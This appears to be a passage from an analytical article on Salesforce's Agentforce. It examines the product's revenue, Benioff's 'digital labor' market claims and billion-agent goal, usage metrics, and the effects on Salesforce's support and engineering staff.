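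RBC was right about the first year. Thirteen months after the launch, Agentforce brought in little more than 1% of Salesforce's revenue, so leaving it out of a forecast would have made little difference. The next nine months seem to fit Wedbush's view better. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue roughly tripled to $1.5 billion, which is a lot for a two-year-old software product but still a small part of Salesforce's business.

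Agentforce accounts for a larger share of Salesforce's revenue growth than of its total revenue. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce said in August 2026 that Agentforce's annualized revenue had risen 240% in a year, which implies an increase of about $1.1 billion. Over the same period, total revenue rose 11%, or about $4.5 billion at an annual rate. If all the added Agentforce revenue was new to Salesforce, it made up nearly a quarter of the total increase.

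Agentforce's annual recurring revenue (ARR) probably was not all new revenue. A customer that converts licences into Flex Credits could raise Agentforce's ARR without paying Salesforce more in total. When one licence covers both ordinary software and an agent, Salesforce also has to decide how much of the price to attribute to Agentforce. ARR excludes the cost of running the agents, so it can't confirm Benioff's remark about margins. It also doesn't measure results for customers, who may have signed contracts hoping for savings they have yet to see. Renewals would be better evidence of those results, but many of the contracts are too recent to have come up for renewal.

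Two figures are easy to confuse with Agentforce's revenue. The first is the combined annual recurring revenue that Salesforce often gives for Agentforce and Data 360, most recently about $3.9 billion. Agentforce accounted for only about two fifths of that, and some of the rest probably came with Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025. The second is revenue from "Agentforce Apps", one of two categories into which Salesforce (2026) began dividing its revenue in May 2026. The company's reason was that Agentforce is now "deeply embedded across every application", so the category includes the applications as well as the agents and is far larger than sales of agents alone.

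### The December 2026 results

Salesforce's results of December 2, 2026 contain no separate ARR figure for Agentforce. Faisal reports that the company instead gave a count of tasks completed by its AI, which measures use rather than payment. Agentforce's ARR was still rising when last published, so there is no particular reason to think Salesforce was hiding a fall. But investors lost the most direct answer to their 2024 question just as the figure was becoming large enough to matter.

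Revenue for the quarter was $11.63 billion, up 13% and above Wall Street's forecast, but the shares fell more than 10% after hours. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributes the fall to Salesforce's revenue forecast for the next quarter of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion, below the $12.34 billion analysts expected. Free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, had also fallen by a third.

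Benioff told analysts that the seats customers buy for their employees were "durable". He had gone further in August, according to *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026): "We're told agents accessing our system would kill apps—well, actually, usage is exploding". His evidence was a sixfold rise in calls to Salesforce's applications from AI agents. But he didn't give the number of seats in either remark, and a company could make six times as many calls with half the employees because software makes them.

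The growth rate gives a rough indication of whether agents are replacing seats. Informatica contributed $470 million to the quarter's revenue and nothing a year earlier. Without it, Salesforce grew by between 8% and 9%, about the same as the 8% it reported in August 2024, before it had sold any Agentforce conversations. If Agentforce was adding two or three percentage points by then, as the July figures suggest, the rest of the business was growing more slowly than before. That is far from the collapse in seats that Weiss's investors feared. Any slowdown could come from agents replacing some seats or from the ordinary slowing of a very large company.

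## Digital labor and the goal of a billion agents

"Digital labor" is Benioff's term for AI agents, and later robots, that a company buys to do work. Software vendors normally sell tools for employees and compete for a customer's software budget. A vendor that sells work can also compete for the customer's much larger spending on wages. The term became Salesforce's main slogan about three months after Agentforce launched.

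### How the slogan changed

Salesforce's launch release of September 12, 2024, described a "limitless digital workforce" and agents that "augment employees", but did not use the words "digital labor". Brian Millham repeated the phrase "limitless digital workforce" at a preview for press and analysts the day before Dreamforce, according to *Agentforce Pushes Salesforce Forward at Dreamforce 2024*, an account by an analyst who attended. Nobody used the phrase in the main keynote. The analyst suspected that Salesforce did not want to alienate its "Trailblazers", the community of people who work with its software.

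That is a guess, but there was a recent warning. Burleigh (2025) recounts in *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead* that the human resources software company Lattice had announced that summer that it would give "digital workers" official employee records, goals and even a manager, then dropped the idea three days later after a backlash online. At Dreamforce, a press panel took a question about the loss of entry-level jobs, and Salesforce's chief people officer pointed to internships and education programs. The analyst who attended thought the panel had not really explained how young people would get the experience that routine work used to give them.

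In a November 25 essay for TIME, the magazine he owns, Benioff wrote that technology had so far offered people tools for doing work and was now providing "digital labor that performs tasks autonomously" (*How new digital workers will lead to an unlimited age*, 2024). He had not used the term "digital labor" at Dreamforce, according to UNLEASH's *Marc Benioff* (2024). On December 3, about six weeks after Agentforce went on sale, he opened an earnings call by announcing "the rise of digital labor" and called Salesforce its largest supplier, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

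On December 17, Salesforce (2024) launched Agentforce 2.0 as "the digital labor platform for enterprises". At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following month, Benioff told executives that they would be the last to lead all-human workforces. By October 2025 he was promoting the "agentic enterprise" instead. The Letter Two's *Salesforce's Benioff Pushes the Agentic Enterprise, But Questions Loom Over Agentforce's Impact* (2025) describes digital labor as one stage in a series of pitches that began with educating customers about agents.

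### The wage bill as a market

At the December 17 event, Benioff put the market for Slack at about $100 billion and for CRM at about $200 billion, then asked how anybody could size a market for labor. His answer, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Marc Benioff predicts a future with a limitless AI workforce* (2025), was "not just in the billions but in the trillions". He also counted robots as digital labor, including the driverless Waymo taxi that had brought him to the event.

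In an essay for TIME, Benioff also made an economic argument for agents. An economy grows when it has more workers or when each worker produces more. The workforce is stagnating or shrinking in some regions, so growth there has to come from higher productivity, which he argued agents can provide. He wrote that AI was partly responsible for a 2.2% rise in productivity in the third quarter of 2024. Agentforce went on sale after that quarter ended, so it could not have contributed.

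Companies spend more on wages than on software, but the wage bill overstates what vendors can earn, because a customer buys an agent only if it costs less than the employee. If a $2 conversation replaces a contact that cost about $8, then replacing $1 trillion of labor would bring vendors $250 billion in revenue, and competition would probably reduce that.

Benioff's best examples also fall outside the wage bill, because nobody was doing the work. The recruitment company Adecco receives 300 million job applications a year and had been able to answer only 10%. College Possible, a nonprofit that helps students prepare for college, built a virtual counselor in under a week, and Benioff noted that California has roughly one counselor for every 500 students. Agents could be very useful here, but these employers had left the work undone rather than pay human wages for it. It is therefore presumably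 worth less to them than those wages, and no existing payroll shows what they would pay for it.

Benioff's figure for the market varied a good deal:

- In December 2024, he called agents a "$1 trillion" market in an interview for Yahoo Finance's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on a $1 trillion opportunity*, at about the time he was telling the audience in San Francisco "trillions".
- In March 2025, the company credited a figure of $6 trillion to unnamed "experts" in Salesforce's *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity* (2025). The link leads to a form on Salesforce's own site, the same one it uses to offer a report by Futurum Research on returns from Agentforce.
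- In June 2025, Benioff said that companies would deploy $3 trillion to $12 trillion of digital labor, including robots, according to PYMNTS's *Salesforce Says AI Is Doing 30% of Its Coding and Customer Service*.

None of these accounts includes a calculation, a target year or a list of the jobs involved. The June range runs from half to double the March figure, so it may be the same estimate with a wide margin. The estimate does not seem to have a published basis.

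*The Digital Labor Economy* (Webber, La Croce et al., 2025), an IDC study sponsored by Salesforce, does have a method behind its forecasts, but it appeared in October 2025, too late to be the source of Benioff's range. It forecasts that the world will spend a total of $3.34 trillion on AI supporting digital labor from 2025 to 2030, with a total economic impact of $13 trillion. These resemble the two ends of Benioff's range, but they are six-year totals, and the forecast for spending in 2030 alone is $1.1 trillion. The $13 trillion is even further from a measure of market size, since it includes suppliers' revenue, gains to the companies using AI, and household spending from the resulting wages.

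IDC also defines digital labor broadly. Its study leaves out robots but covers software and services for knowledge work, including the generative AI assistants that Salesforce had dismissed as outdated when it launched Agentforce. In IDC's survey of 823 workers, AI agents made up on average only 14% of the AI tools they used. Generative AI assistants made up 35%, and older chatbots and rule-based automation made up the rest. Much of the $3.34 trillion would therefore go to products other than the autonomous agents Benioff was selling.

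### A billion of what?

The unit is also unclear in the goal of a billion agents. Benioff first mentioned it on the August 28, 2024 earnings call, as a personal goal for the end of fiscal 2026, which fell on January 31, 2026. He said that the trials had already identified 100 million consumers or more, then added "call it, 200 million". He was counting consumers, and told the analysts that "it's only one agent" talking to all of them, according to AlphaStreet.

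Two companies probably account for most of that figure. On the same call, Benioff said that OpenTable had 160 million diners and that the healthcare company in the trials had 20 million consumers. By this measure, seven companies the size of OpenTable would reach a billion with one agent each, even if none of their diners used it.

In the September release, the goal became "one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". The release left out the explanation from the August call, and most readers would take the phrase to mean a billion separate agents. At Dreamforce a few days later, Benioff told the press he wanted thousands of customers live on Agentforce and a billion consumers interacting with agents by the next Dreamforce, Computer Weekly reported. This target was stricter than the August goal in one respect, because consumers counted only if they used an agent. It also moved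 the deadline up to autumn 2025.

In June 2025, Benioff told an interviewer that Salesforce was "remarkably on track" to reach a billion agents. He said about 5,000 customers were deploying Agentforce and that it was amazing how many agents were "getting spawned". If he meant agents that customers had set up, they would have needed an average of 200,000 each by December. The word "spawned" suggests that he was counting a new agent each time a conversation started. Salesforce's own help site had about 32,000 conversations a week in late 2024, a rate of 1.7 million a year. Reaching a billion in a year would take about 600 sites as busy as that one, which is ambitious but not absurd for 5,000 customers.

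The table shows how much depends on the choice of unit.

| Unit | Number | When |
|---|---|---|
| Companies deploying Agentforce | about 5,000 | June 2025 |
| Agents that customers built at Dreamforce | over 10,000 | September 2024 |
| Conversations between Salesforce's agents and its own customers | over 1 million | the six to nine months to July 2025 |
| Consumers of the companies in the trials | 100 million to 200 million | August 2024 |
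| Agentic Work Units | 7.2 billion | the quarter ended October 2026 |

Salesforce does not seem to have published a final count for any of the deadlines. Without an agreed unit for counting agents, it would be hard to show whether the company met its goal.

### What Salesforce counts instead

Customer numbers are more informative than agent numbers, but they also need careful interpretation. Benioff often points out that all 135,000 Salesforce customers have Agentforce and only need to switch it on. In December 2024, about 1,000 had started building with it and hundreds had gone live, according to UNLEASH. Evans (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff* that more than 1,000 had agents in production by the end of January. The 5,000 customers described as "deploying" Agentforce in June 2025 were under 4% of the total, and may include companies that were still setting it up.

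Salesforce has also published the number of deals, which rose from 200 in the first week or so of sales to 29,000 by January 31, 2026. A customer can sign a deal without having a working agent, and one customer can sign several deals.

Salesforce at first measured use of the product in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. In December 2025, it put "3.2 trillion tokens" in the headline of its quarterly results. In Salesforce's next quarterly results, Benioff gave a figure of nearly 20 trillion. The first number was for Agentforce, while he described the second as what "we've consumed", so some of the sixfold jump may come from a wider definition. Under either definition, tokens measure how much text the model processes rather than whether it succeeds, so an agent that repeats failed steps before giving up uses more of them than one that answers correctly the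 first time.

Salesforce tries to measure output with the Agentic Work Unit, which counts tasks completed by its AI agents and features. After restating the measure, the company reported 7.2 billion units for the quarter ended October 2026, or about a billion every 13 days.

The number is a poor measure of labor unless the size of a typical task is known. If each unit saves an employee one minute, 7.2 billion units equal the work of roughly 230,000 full-time employees. If each saves one second, they equal the work of about 4,000. The total also includes units completed by AI features that help employees with their own work, which is closer to what a copilot does than to what a digital worker does.

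### Workers or tools

On the December 2024 earnings call, Benioff said, "These agents are not tools. They are becoming collaborators", because, he argued, they work around the clock, analyze data, make decisions and take action. Forrester objected to the idea of digital labor in 2025, arguing that the agents are tools doing mundane tasks and are not digital workers.

The early customer cases, such as Wiley's password resets, mostly support Forrester. An agent chooses from a list of actions that somebody else wrote, while an employee can notice that a procedure makes no sense, take on a job nobody planned for and be held responsible for the result. The IDC study that Salesforce paid for also does little to support Benioff, since IDC describes digital labor as the use of technologies and refers to "digital labor tools".

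Benioff would have a stronger case if he claimed only that agents perform labor, not that they are workers. In December 2024, the interviewer Diane Brady told him that his imagined hospital agent, which checks whether patients have finished their medicine, sounded like a high-end chatbot. "It's not a somebody, it's software", he replied in Fortune's *Agentic AI is a 'new labor model, new productivity model'* (2024), but he said it takes the role of somebody who would otherwise have made the call. That seems right, since companies pay people to do even mundane tasks such as resetting a password. If an agent does the task with no employee involved, the company has bought a small amount of labor, whatever one calls the software. Forrester's objection is strongest against the larger claim that a company can hire agents into jobs as it hires people.

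### Salesforce's own staff

Salesforce calls itself "customer zero" for Agentforce, so its workforce is a fair place to look for digital labor. Benioff told Brady that the company had about 9,000 customer support employees and about 13,000 software engineers.

Salesforce put Agentforce on its help site in October 2024. Two months later, according to ERP Today's *Salesforce*, Benioff said that queries passed to employees had dropped from 10,000 a week to around 5,000, out of 32,000 conversations, and that the agents were resolving 83%. The 5,000 are 16% of the total, close to the 17% left unresolved, so "resolved" appears to mean not passed to an employee, which includes people who gave up.

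Benioff said that support employees were less busy and that he was thinking of moving 1,000 to 4,000 of them to other jobs, mainly in sales. The drop in queries supports the low end of that range. The help site handled more than 2 million support cases a year, or about 38,000 a week, which is around four for each of the 9,000 employees. At that rate, 5,000 fewer cases a week would free about 1,200 people. This estimate is rough because not everyone in support handles cases, and the cases that reach an employee are probably harder. Moving 4,000 people would require agents to take over more than two fifths of the work. Benioff had told investors to expect something close to that, with Agentforce deflecting between a quarter and a half of annual case volume.

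Benioff told Fortune (2025) that by July 2025 agents had held over a million conversations with customers, while employees had held about a million in the same period. Agents were therefore handling about half of the conversations, less than the 83% figure suggests. The 83% and the one-half share may be compatible if many customers phoned or otherwise reached an employee without trying the agent first. Benioff also said that support costs were down 17%. In June he had put the agents' accuracy at about 93%, without saying how Salesforce measured it. If the other 7% were wrong answers, a million conversations would include 70,000 of them.

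Later in 2025, reports put the support staff at about 5,000, down from 9,000. The cut of about 4,000 jobs, or 44%, matches the top of the range Benioff had mentioned to Brady. It would be a much larger effect than the 17% saving in July, although some of the cut may have come after July and Salesforce also has to pay to run the agents.

The two totals don't show how many of the 4,000 people stayed with the company. When Fortune asked in July whether he was moving support staff to other roles or shrinking the workforce, Benioff said he was "constantly moving people around". Millham had announced in December 2024 that Salesforce was hiring 1,400 salespeople in one quarter, but even if support employees had taken every one of those jobs, about 2,600 would have needed to find other work.

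Salesforce froze engineering hiring for fiscal 2026. Benioff said his head of engineering did not want any new engineers because the department had become more than 30% more productive, with the help of Agentforce and "other special tricks". For 13,000 engineers, a 30% gain is equivalent to adding 3,900. Six months later, he said AI was doing 30% to 50% of the work in engineering, coding, support and service. If people were still producing as much as before, AI doing half the work would mean that total output had doubled. He may have meant a share of tasks or lines of code, which would be less impressive. The freeze is consistent with higher productivity, but companies also stop hiring to save money, and the "other special tricks" make it hard to tell how much of any gain came from Agentforce.

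At the launch, Salesforce promised to augment employees and give "relief to overstretched teams". Benioff similarly said at Davos that the technology was meant to support employees, not replace them. But a month earlier he had told Brady that digital workers would replace human workers in some cases, augment them in others, and do some jobs that nobody had done before. The launch promise held reasonably well for Salesforce's engineers, because the company kept them and expected more from them. In customer support, the AI agents took over enough of the work that Salesforce wanted far fewer people to do it.
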